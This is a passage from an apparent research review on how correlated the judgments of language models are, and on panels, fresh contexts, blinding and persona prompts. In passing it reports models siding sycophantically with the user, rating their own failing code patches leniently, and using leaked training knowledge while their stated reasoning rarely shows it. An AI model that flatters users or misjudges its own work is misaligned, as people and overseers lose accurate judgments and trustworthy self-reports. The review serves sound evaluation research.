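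Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If that still holds, people who pick the best model from each developer are choosing the models most likely to make the same mistakes. Kohli's panel fits this pattern. Two models from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, hardly more than the average of 0.39 for models from different developers. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while Gemini and Llama 4 Scout were at only 0.16. Keeping just the best model from each of the seven developers reduced the panel from 2.18 independent votes to 1.93.

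More models cannot make up for this. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that for yes/no questions, even an unlimited number of equally correlated models keeps a certain error rate. In their calculation, each model has a hidden score on each question, made up of a part common to all models and a part of its own, and answers wrongly when the score falls below a threshold. With enough models, their own parts cancel out, and the majority is wrong whenever the common part is low enough to make most of them fail. If each model alone has an error rate of ε and the hidden scores have a correlation of ρ, the remaining error rate is

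Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For models that are wrong 20% of the time, the limit is 3% at a correlation of 0.2, about 12% at 0.5 and 17% at 0.8. Nothing in the derivation depends on where the answers come from, so the same limits apply to different prompts for one model.

An average of many models' forecasts can even be less accurate than answering 50% to every question. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 models on 94 questions that were settled after all the models had been trained. The plain average had a mean squared error of 0.313, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

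### One good model or a well-chosen panel

In Kohli's data, the best single model roughly matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone would have made the panel slightly more accurate on MNLI.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also found that a single model can be more accurate than a mixed group. Google's model alone beat the mixed groups at estimating disks and forecasting the 2026 football World Cup, and Anthropic's beat them at rating papers. In a fourth task, the best model's lead could have been due to chance. Google's model was the best on disks and football but the worst on the fourth task, so someone without labelled examples could not have known which model to trust. A mixed panel is reasonable in that situation because it avoids relying on the wrong model.

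People may still be a better source of independent judgments. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine models. This comparison favours people because the most common human answer counted as correct, so mistakes shared by most people did not count as errors. On Spiro's questions, the human crowd had a mean squared error of 0.084 and the best model 0.161, but people could follow the news while the models saw only the question and its background.

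With labelled examples, one can also weight the models. Douven fitted weights on 160 earlier questions, which reduced the error on the 94 newer ones from 0.313 to 0.241. Models whose errors differed from the others' got higher weights, and a model's weight had almost no relation to its accuracy. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, so the combined forecast went down when theirs went up. Still, 0.241 is barely better than answering 50% every time, and the weighted forecast beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions.

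Weighting the judges helped even less in Kohli's panel. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that also accounted for correlations between judges raised it to 72.4% but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

Choosing different models may work better than reweighting similar ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose such models without labelled examples. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the answers of each pair of models compressed together, after allowing for their length and the characters they used. Texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs with fewer shared patterns chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten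 benchmarks, though the relationship was modest (average correlation −0.22). Panels of five models chosen by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels.

Anyone with labelled cases can measure the error correlation. In Kohli's data, 200 to 300 items were enough for a stable estimate of how many independent votes a panel was equivalent to. The same calculation works for several prompts to one model.

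## The case for changing what the model can see: fresh contexts and blinding

A third position is that a second judgment repeats the error of the first mainly because of what is still in the context. If a teacher asks a model to reconsider a mark in the same conversation, every new word depends on text that includes the old mark, the reasons for it and anything that biased it, such as the student's name. This material stays in the context even if the teacher tells the model to disregard it. People who hold this view therefore recommend removing it, either by starting a fresh context or by blinding.

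After several weeks, people are less influenced by their earlier judgments, partly because they forget them. A model needs no delay, because a new session starts without the earlier text unless the software inserts notes from previous chats. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) therefore rejects the comparison between a new session and a person taking a break from a problem.

The new session still runs on the same weights. Suppose a judgment has a mean squared error of 100, made up of three uncorrelated parts: 60 from the weights, 30 from something misleading in the context and 10 from sampling noise.

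| Two judgments averaged | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Both in the misleading context | 95 |
| One in the misleading context, one in a clean one | 72.5 |
| Both in clean contexts | 65 |

Asking twice in clean contexts is better than averaging one clean judgment with the original, because that average keeps a quarter of the squared error the context added. More clean sessions are ordinary resampling, and no number of them brings the squared error below 60. But if the deleted text contained evidence whose absence adds more than 30 to the squared error, two clean judgments are worse than two in the original context.

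### When the first answer stays in view

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a model seeing its own earlier answer. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, chose between two possible latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. A second prompt then asked for a final answer. Half of the versions of this prompt showed the model's first answer, and the other half replaced it with "xx". Some prompts also contained invented advice attributed to another model. The experiment is impossible with people, because their first answer can't be erased from memory.

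The model changed 32.5% of its answers when they were hidden from it and 13.1% when it could see them. When it received no advice, it never changed an answer it could see, so its second judgment only repeated the first. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the prompt contained no new evidence.

The model was doing more than copying the answer it could see. On a very easy task, Kumaran and colleagues replaced its correct first answer with a wrong one, and the model changed the visible answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the answer was its own. The effect also disappeared when they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model.

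Hiding the model's first answer made it more easily swayed by other opinions in the prompt. When the invented adviser disagreed, the model switched answers 85% of the time if its own answer was hidden and 39% if it was visible. With the answer hidden, its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. Someone who hides the first judgment should therefore hide other people's opinions too. These figures don't measure whether the new answers were better.

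### Errors in the model's own text

A related finding concerns mistakes that a model leaves alone in its own text but corrects in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places. In one version the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the wrong answer stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

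1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own, the blind spot is 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not write long chains of reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

These models had the knowledge to correct the errors, since they corrected the same errors in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training on polished answers, which rarely show anyone noticing a mistake and fixing it. Further training on 5,306 examples, many of which included such corrections, cut the blind spot of a small Llama model by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, so this argument for a fresh context is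 weaker for them.

Planted errors also make the problem look easier to solve than it is. Tsui collected errors that models had made on their own and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. Presenting the errors this way helped, but the models still caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, as we would expect if errors come from training.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, followed this up with nine models from 2024 and 2025. They put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's reasoning and asked it to check its work. In other versions, they added an identical copy of the claim, labelled as a user message, tool output or a note from memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. In ten of these, the most effective label made the model explicitly reject the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. In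 the other two, models already rejected at least two thirds of the errors without any label.

This supports fresh contexts less than it may seem, because the original claim stayed in the model's reasoning. The improvement came from adding a labelled copy of the claim, not from removing anything. Putting the claim in brackets without saying where it came from produced part of the effect. Final answers did not become more accurate either, because the models had often worked out the correct value without mentioning the error. The change is therefore useful to someone who wants a list of mistakes, but does little for someone who wants a more accurate answer.

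### Reviewing work in a new session

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of the same work inside and outside the conversation that produced it. Models wrote code patches for real software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct on a ten-point scale. The software's own tests then showed which patches worked.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Most of the drop occurred because failing patches received higher ratings inside the conversation.

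The conversation format alone did not cause this. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats, as though it had written them, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. In a related test, stating in a new context that the model had written the code typically moved average ratings by less than half a point. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more did not consistently reduce the leniency, so reasoning models may still need a separate reviewer even if they have little of Tsui's blind spot. An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for a reviewer that doesn't run the code, and the drop might be smaller with a different choice of bugs.

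Song tested fresh-session review on a wider range of work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 samples (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed every sample three times under each of four conditions.

Precision is the share of a review's reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

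| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, finished work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

In the first version of the paper, Song reported that the new session with only the finished work beat all three alternatives. The second version corrects this. In one of the three runs of the single same-session review, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song could not confirm that the model had produced them. Excluding that run raises the p-value for the new session's lead over a single same-session review from 0.043 to 0.26, so the lead could be due to chance.

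The new session's lead over a second review in the same session remained significant after the correction (p = 0.004), but it varied greatly between runs. The new session scored 37.2% against 18.7% in the first run, 25.0% against 22.5% in the second, and 23.7% against 23.9% in the third. The model also reviewed the Korean work in Korean in the original session but in English in the new ones. Using English might have raised the new sessions' scores, because models often reason better in English, or lowered them, because the scoring program compared the reviews' wording with Korean descriptions of the errors.

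Given Song's data, anyone who wants a second review should probably get it from a new session, though a new-session review is not clearly better than the first review in the old session. Song did not track which errors each review found, so the experiment does not show how many errors a user would catch by combining reviews from the old and new sessions.

### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

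Blinding would be much easier if telling a model to ignore a piece of information worked as well as deleting it. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a promotion. Yes was always the favourable answer.

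They wrote each of 65 decisions in eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, which made 520 prompts. They also wrote a blinded version of each decision that left out race and gender and referred to the person as "they". The answers to the blinded prompts show what a model decides when the information really is missing. Nobody can observe this in people who already have the information, because we can't see what they would have decided without it. The models tested were GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

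Christian and Mazor measured the answers in logits. If p is the probability of yes and 1 − p the probability of no, the logit is

ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is 0 at a probability of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Each extra logit multiplies the odds of yes by about 2.7. The table shows how far the answers were from the blinded answers on average, in either direction.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
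|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a redacted copy | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and asking the models what they would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender moved them furthest. For GPT-4.1, a distance of 3.85 logits means the odds of yes differed by a factor of about 47, and 9.24 logits means a factor of about 10,000.

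The last row comes closest to blinding but doesn't achieve it, because the original version was still in the conversation. The researchers added a version without race and gender a few paragraphs later and told the model to imagine that it had never seen the original.

The instructions reduced the average differences between groups, and with the redacted copy no significant differences by race or gender remained. But the answers also changed in other ways. When asked to decide as if it did not know, Qwen became much more likely to answer yes for everyone. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 originally favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits, but with the same instruction it favoured female applicants by 1.95. A user who checked only the average gap between groups could miss both changes.

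The distances may look worse than they are, for two reasons. First, the instructions changed the wording of the question while the blinded prompts kept the default wording, so some of the extra distance may be a response to the new wording rather than a failure to ignore race and gender. Second, a large distance in logits need not change a decision. Moving from 5 logits to 14 raises the probability of yes only from 99.3% to almost exactly 100%. The results also concern fairness rather than accuracy, because these decisions have no correct answers.

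### Letting the model consult a blinded copy

Unlike a person, a program can put the question to a copy of itself that never received the information. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a new session of the same model and returns its answer. A model could use it to send a version of the case without race and gender and get the copy's answer.

The models seldom used the tool unless they had a reason to. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used it in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. When told to decide as if they did not know race and gender, GPT-4.1 used it in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. When told not to discriminate, the models almost never used it. The redaction was also unreliable. When the models were told to ignore race and gender, gendered pronouns remained in a third of GPT-4.1's calls and 78% of Qwen's, and some calls left out the question.

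The researchers therefore wrote the redacted prompts themselves and inserted the copy's answer into the conversation as if the model had requested it. Both models overwhelmingly adopted that answer. Their decisions came closer to the blinded ones than they did with no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. This is largely to be expected, because the models were mostly repeating blinded answers. Someone who can redact the prompt could skip the conversation and use the copy's answer directly.

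The models were less compliant when the user had something at stake. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning, and always gave both sides' accounts in full, varying only their order and the labels "my side" and "their side". Making one party the user raised support for that party by an average of 9.3 logits for GPT-4.1 and 16.1 for Qwen. When told not to be biased in the user's favour, GPT-4.1 overcorrected and was biased against the user by 5.9 logits.

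The blinded copy saw the parties as, for instance, Person D and Person Q. GPT-4.1 followed its copy's verdict in 79% of cases and Qwen in 85%. But GPT-4.1 followed 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that did not, and for Qwen the figures were 94% and 89%. (Qwen's overall rate is lower than both of its separate rates, so the researchers must have calculated them differently or made an error.)

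Christian and Mazor conclude that the models sometimes knowingly sided with the user. A simpler explanation is that seeing which side was the user's already made the models lean that way, so they accepted verdicts for the user more often than verdicts against. In either case, the final decision was not blind, because the model that made it had both the copy's verdict and the information the copy lacked.

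### Knowledge that is not in the context

Neither a new session nor redaction can remove what a model learned in training.

This matters when researchers test forecasting on past events, because the model may have read what happened. A common remedy is to tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 questions, setting the date at 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. If the instruction worked, the models would forecast both groups equally well.

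It closed only 48% of the gap. Human forecasters had almost the same mean squared error on the earlier and later questions, 0.232 and 0.243, while the models' errors were 0.11 and 0.24, so the earlier questions were not just easier. A comparison of two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024 also suggests that seeing outcomes in training lowers error. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran until January 2025, had an error of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, had an error of 0.204, although the two models were about equally accurate on questions whose outcomes neither had seen.

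Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the problem. Models trained to reason at length referred to later events in only about 1% of their explanations, yet they had a larger remaining gap than the other models, 0.086 compared with 0.064 when answering directly. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

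The leaked knowledge made these forecasts more accurate, but a false belief learned in training should be just as hard to suppress with an instruction. A user who wants a judgment made without a particular piece of knowledge needs a model that never learned it. For forecasts, Li and colleagues recommend testing only on events after training ended.

### What removal costs

The text that carries an error into the next answer may also contain what the model needs to answer well. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, examined both effects in real conversations. In one, the user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that was wrong for the new method when it could see its earlier reply, but wrote correct code when that reply was removed.

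They had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer later messages in such conversations with different parts of the history deleted, and GPT-5 compared the answers.

| What the model still saw | Quality compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | often as good or better |
| Last exchange only | often as good |
| User's messages only | slightly worse |
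| Current message only | much worse |

About 36% of the later messages made sense without any history, and the rest needed some. For a second judgment, keeping only the user's messages is most useful, because it preserves the question and the evidence while removing the model's earlier conclusions. A summary of the model's replies may be better for continuing a conversation, but it can contain the earlier answer, which should be hidden from the model when it makes a second judgment.

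Earlier answers can sometimes help a model notice a bias of its own. The method in *B-score* (2025) compares how often a model picks an option in 30 separate sessions with how often it picks that option in a conversation where it can see its previous answers:

B(a) = P(a in separate sessions) − P(a in one conversation)

If a model asked for a random digit picks 7 in 70% of separate sessions but only 10% of the time when it can see its earlier picks, the score for 7 is 0.6. The preference repeats across separate sessions because the model can't see that it has already said 7. When a question has a correct answer and the model reliably gives it, the two frequencies are about the same, so the score is close to zero. A large positive score is therefore a warning that resampling in fresh contexts may be repeating the same bias, though a more even spread of answers is not necessarily more accurate.

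Blinding can also make judgments less accurate, because information that could bias a judgment may be correct. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models look for mistakes in 237 solutions to difficult physics problems, with and without the correct final answer. They scored each model by averaging the share of flawed solutions it flagged and the share of sound ones it passed, so guessing would score 50%. Seeing the correct answer raised the average score from 63.7% to 79.6%.

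Nearly all of that gain came from comparing final answers. Reviewers who saw the correct answer flagged solutions with wrong final answers about 30 percentage points more often than blinded reviewers did. They were no better, and possibly worse, at flagging flawed reasoning that reached the right answer.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the reviewers false answers as if they were correct, and left the solutions unchanged. When the false answer matched a solution's wrong answer, reviewers flagged that solution 66 points less often than when they saw the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they saw no answer. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, they flagged that solution 58 points more often. In 83% of these new false alarms, they placed the supposed mistake at a step in the middle of the reasoning.

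Showing the answer therefore relies on it being right. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 problems they examined closely came with an answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense, and they corrected or removed such cases before the test. If several reviewers see the same wrong answer, they all share the error.

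## Whether a persona changes the judgment or only its wording

Blinding removes information from the context, while a persona prompt adds a description of who is supposed to be answering. That description contains no evidence about the question. Users hope that prompting the model to answer as a strict examiner, a kind teacher and an engineer will reveal different mistakes in the same work.

A persona could change the judgment itself in three ways. It could affect what the model recalls; the word "engineer", for example, might make it more likely to recall a rule about units. It could change which considerations count, so that a teacher persona gives credit for a sound method despite a wrong result. Or it could move the threshold, so that a strict examiner persona requires better work for the same mark.

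A persona that brings in different knowledge or considerations can make averaging more useful, because it can change which cases the model gets wrong. A persona that only shifts the model's threshold adds no new information. For example, if it lowers every mark by four points, averaging its marks with the original ones lowers them all by two, which is the same as subtracting two points from the original marks without asking the model again.

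The same is true of verdicts, though it is harder to see. Suppose a model gives a hidden score to each of 100 solutions, half of them sound, and passes those above a threshold. Suppose also that a persona changes only the threshold.

| Judge | Sound solutions passed | Flawed solutions passed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 73 |
| No persona | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80 |
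| Lenient | 48 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 73 |
| Majority of the three | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80 |

Each judge passes every solution that a stricter judge passes, so the majority always agrees with the middle judge, whose verdict is the one the model gives without a persona. The personas therefore don't change the panel's verdict, even though the judges' errors are only weakly correlated. The correlation is about −0.17 between the strict and lenient judges and averages 0.19 over all three pairs, which would make the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. It is low because the strict judge fails sound solutions and the lenient judge passes flawed ones, but the other two judges outvote each of these mistakes.

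### Two thousand economists

Every quarter the European Central Bank (ECB) asks a panel of economists to forecast inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer the same survey using 2,368 different economist personas.

The researchers took the persona descriptions from PersonaHub, a public collection of about 370 million. They searched it for monetary policy, then removed near-duplicates and any description that named a real person. GPT-4o mini then kept only those that were about the euro area, knowledgeable about monetary policy and neutral in tone. One of the remaining descriptions is of someone who studies how closely the economic cycles of the euro area and the United States move together.

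For each of 50 survey rounds between 2013 and 2025, GPT-4o answered once as each persona. Every prompt also contained the date, the ECB's latest press release and recent economic data. For comparison, the model answered each round 100 times without a persona.

The personas made no measurable difference to accuracy. The median forecasts with and without them had average errors within 0.01 percentage points of each other (p = 0.31). Both medians come from so many answers that sampling noise barely affects this test of whether the personas move the model's typical forecast closer to the truth.

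The personas also rarely disagreed. The table shows the standard deviation of the forecasts in a typical round, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Personas | Human panel |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| Inflation, long term | 0.009 | 0.210 |
| Growth, current year | 0.040 | 0.183 |
| Unemployment, current year | 0.047 | 0.194 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.024 | 0.582 |

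In a typical round, at least half of the personas gave exactly the same figure for current-year inflation.

This means averaging can help very little, because it reduces squared error by an amount equal to the spread. For current-year inflation, the personas' spread was 0.030², or 0.0009. Their median missed by 0.20 points on average, which is 0.04 when squared, so averaging could remove only about 2% of a single persona's squared error. The same rough calculation for the human panel gives up to about 40%. The human median was about as accurate as the personas' median, so individual economists must have been less accurate than individual personas, and averaging their differing forecasts made up for it.

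The personas may have agreed partly because of how they were chosen. The neutrality filter removed descriptions that expressed an opinion, such as one of a technologist who sees central banks as an obstacle to growth, and these were probably the most likely to disagree. Iadisernia and Camassa suggest testing adversarial perspectives next. Each persona also answered only once per round, so it is unclear from their data how much of the small spread came from the descriptions and how much from random word choice.

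### Personas of real forecasters

An American study, *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict this result. It simulated the survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which publishes the names of most of its panel members. The researchers collected each member's university, degree, job, employer and country of origin from sources such as LinkedIn. They gave GPT-4o mini these details with the person's name, recent economic data and the median forecast from the previous survey, and had it make forecasts for every quarter from 1999 to 2023.

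Hansen and colleagues then removed one kind of information after another and measured how much the errors grew compared with the full prompt.

| Removed from the prompt | Increase in error for real GDP |
|---|---|
| Personal details | 4% to 15% |
| Personal details and economic data | 8% to 37% |
| Personal details, economic data and past median forecasts | 53% to 757% |

The ranges cover different forecasting horizons. For the other variables, removing the personal details usually changed the errors so little that the difference could be due to chance. Iadisernia and Camassa describe the result as a measurable loss of accuracy that partly conflicts with their own findings, but in both studies the personas had little effect, far less than the model's information about the economy.

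Differences in design could explain the remaining gap. Hansen and colleagues used real names, which Iadisernia and Camassa filtered out. A name and an employer might lead the model to views that the economist or the bank has published, which a generic description cannot do. The smaller model may also have depended more on the prompt. If the generic forecaster answered fewer times per quarter than the panel of personas, part of the panel's advantage came from having more answers.

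Hansen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that personal details help the model account for the part of a forecaster's bias that follows from personal characteristics. That makes sense if the goal is to imitate a panel, but reproducing people's biases improves accuracy only if they cancel out across the panel.

In a conference discussion with the same title, *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Paredes (2025) asked whether the characteristics capture "meaningful heterogeneity" or add "structured bias". The accuracy of the panel's median does not show which. Paredes also asked how temperature affects the disagreement between simulated forecasters. Hansen and colleagues report that their panel reproduced the human panel's spread, but a high temperature can create spread without any difference in knowledge.

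To find where such differences come from, Lin, Sun and Yan (2025) simulated thousands of households and experts, giving each personal characteristics, prior expectations and knowledge. The simulated answers were more alike than those of real people, and removing the components in turn showed that prior expectations were critical to the differences that did appear. But a prior expectation in the prompt is an opinion that the researcher supplied, so if it makes two answers differ, the disagreement comes from the researcher rather than from the model drawing on different parts of its knowledge.

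### Strict and lenient judges

Strict and lenient judges have a reason to disagree, whereas forecasters with different biographies have no obvious reason to disagree about next year's inflation. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested both kinds of judge. Small models, given the reference answer, decided whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct. Each model made 64,824 judgments under each of six personas, giving either a one-word verdict or a verdict after reasoning at length.

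| Judge | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one word | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| Phi-4-mini, after reasoning | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, one word | 87.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 14B, one word | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Phi-4, one word | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.3% |

The lenient persona lowered the Llama model's score by 10 points, and the strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's by 12. Laddha and colleagues explain that the lenient prompt told the judge to give partial credit and forgive errors, so a weak judge accepted wrong answers, while the strict prompt made Phi-4-mini more likely to reject correct ones. Both personas changed the judge's threshold for accepting a solution, and a judge that forgives errors is no longer assessing whether the solution is correct.

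Changing the persona barely affected the two best judges. Qwen3 14B's accuracy varied by 0.08 points across the six personas, which included a logician and a safety reviewer.

Using a panel of personas poses a dilemma. A persona changes little if the model keeps answering the original question, but a model that adopts the persona may apply a different standard, and its verdicts then answer a different question.

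Qwen3 4B is an exception, since its one-word verdicts improved under every persona, though the gain disappeared when the model reasoned before answering. A corrected threshold probably doesn't explain the gain, because strict and lenient instructions should push the threshold in opposite directions. Perhaps any additional instruction about judging would have helped this model.

The strong judges could have made different mistakes under each persona while their accuracy stayed the same. For example, a persona could correct 500 verdicts and spoil another 500, and such a persona would be very useful in a panel. Laddha and colleagues infer from the stable accuracy that personas do not change a strong judge's verdicts, but only comparing individual verdicts could show that.

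The task also left little room for improvement. The best panel of three different judges scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points more than Phi-4 alone. Since using different models gained so little, a persona could hardly have gained more. Judging an essay without a reference answer leaves more room for judges to weigh different considerations and to apply different standards.

Longer reasoning sometimes increased the effect of a persona. For Phi-4-mini, the gap between the best and worst persona grew from 1.1 points to 11.7 when the model reasoned before giving its verdict. Laddha and colleagues suggest that more reasoning gives the persona more text to influence. But the gap shrank for the Llama model and for Qwen3 4B.

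### Experts, names and favourite colours

Many prompt guides recommend telling the model that it is an expert. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this advice with nine open models on 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some personas were experts in the task's subject. A model wrote others to suit each question, ranging from broad (an expert in history) to narrow (an expert in Minoan civilization).

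An expert persona improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The largest Llama model did best, improving on 37% of the tasks with moderately specialized experts and getting worse on none. A Gemma model with narrow experts got worse on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as it improved on. On average, each step towards a more specialized persona raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

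An expert persona suited to the question might therefore bring out slightly more knowledge. But if one expert prompt works better than the plain one, the user can use it every time. A panel needs several expert personas that are wrong on different questions, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested one persona at a time.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Models answered 71.6% of the questions correctly without a persona and 68.0% with the shortest expert persona, which did the least harm. A "Safety Monitor" persona made models refuse up to 17.7 percentage points more of the harmful requests in one test. The personas in this study were better at changing how readily a model refused than at improving its recall.

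Personas can also make a model perform below its ability. The largest Llama and Gemma models in *Principled Personas* often did worse when the prompt described them as less educated. The lower accuracy is faithful to the persona, but it adds errors to the judgments of any panel that includes one like it.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models irrelevant details, either one of 12 names or one of six favourite colours. On 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model, at least one of these details changed accuracy significantly, mostly for the worse. The largest drop was almost 30 percentage points. These figures describe the worst name or colour for each task, so they overstate the effect of a typical one, but irrelevant personas also lowered accuracy on average. Larger models were no less sensitive.

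The models ran at temperature zero, so these changes came from the prompt rather than from random word choice. Mentioning a favourite colour in the prompt can change which algebra problems a model solves, even though the colour is irrelevant to algebra. When a mathematician persona and an engineer persona give different answers, the difference may likewise have nothing to do with their professions.

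Two remedies reduced the problem, but only for the largest models. One was to tell the model to ignore irrelevant details, and the other was to have it answer without a persona and then revise the answer with one. Revising also made the personas' answers more alike, probably because the first answer was still in the context. A persona meant to give a second opinion should therefore start in a fresh context.

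Detailed personas of ordinary people show a similar pattern. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two models personas based on the age, education, income, religion and other characteristics of real American survey participants. Overall, the personas did not clearly improve how well the models matched the participants' answers, compared with the same prompts without personas. Accuracy barely changed on most questions and fell sharply on a few.

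### Two personas in one prompt

*How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (Osborn, Valecha and colleagues, 2025) did find an advantage in combining personas. Models forecast the number of job advertisements in 55 US economic sectors for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Six specialist personas forecast alone and in combination with a "Unified Researcher", a generalist who draws on history, economic shocks and industry knowledge.

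| Specialist | Alone | Combined with the generalist | Upper limit for averaging the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | 2797 | 2128 | 2066 |
| AI specialist | 2253 | 2030 | 1794 |
| Economics researcher | 2040 | 1420 | 1688 |
| HR manager | 1579 | 1478 | 1457 |
| Industry researcher | 1991 | 1364 | 1663 |
| Policy researcher | 2422 | 1544 | 1879 |

The figures are mean squared errors. All six combinations did better than the specialist alone, but none did better than the generalist alone, which had an error of 1335. Three combinations had a slightly lower median error across sectors than the generalist.

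Osborn and colleagues seem to have put both descriptions into one prompt, which produces a single blended forecast rather than an average of two. The last column gives the mean of the two personas' squared errors. Averaging the two forecasts would have guaranteed an error no higher than this, but three of the six blended personas had a higher one.

The generalist may have outperformed the specialists only because its instructions were better. None of the personas did well. Predicting that each quarter would equal the average of the last three known values gave an error of 526, less than half that of the best persona. Osborn and colleagues do not compare the personas with a prompt that has none, so their results cannot show whether any persona helped.

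### A test that would settle the question

The evidence lacks a comparison of error correlations with and without personas, using the same number of answers in both cases and questions with known answers. Iadisernia and Camassa come closest, but they compared the accuracy of two medians, and their personas answered only once per round.

Suppose five personas each answer several hundred questions twice, always in a fresh context, and the plain prompt answers the same questions ten times. If errors are as highly correlated between different personas as within the same persona, the personas add nothing beyond resampling. If the correlation between personas is lower, averaging one answer from each persona still has to beat averaging five plain answers. Lower correlation alone is not enough, because the method templates in Yu and colleagues' experiment usually lowered it but made the vote less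 accurate. The break-even condition sets how much accuracy a persona may lose.

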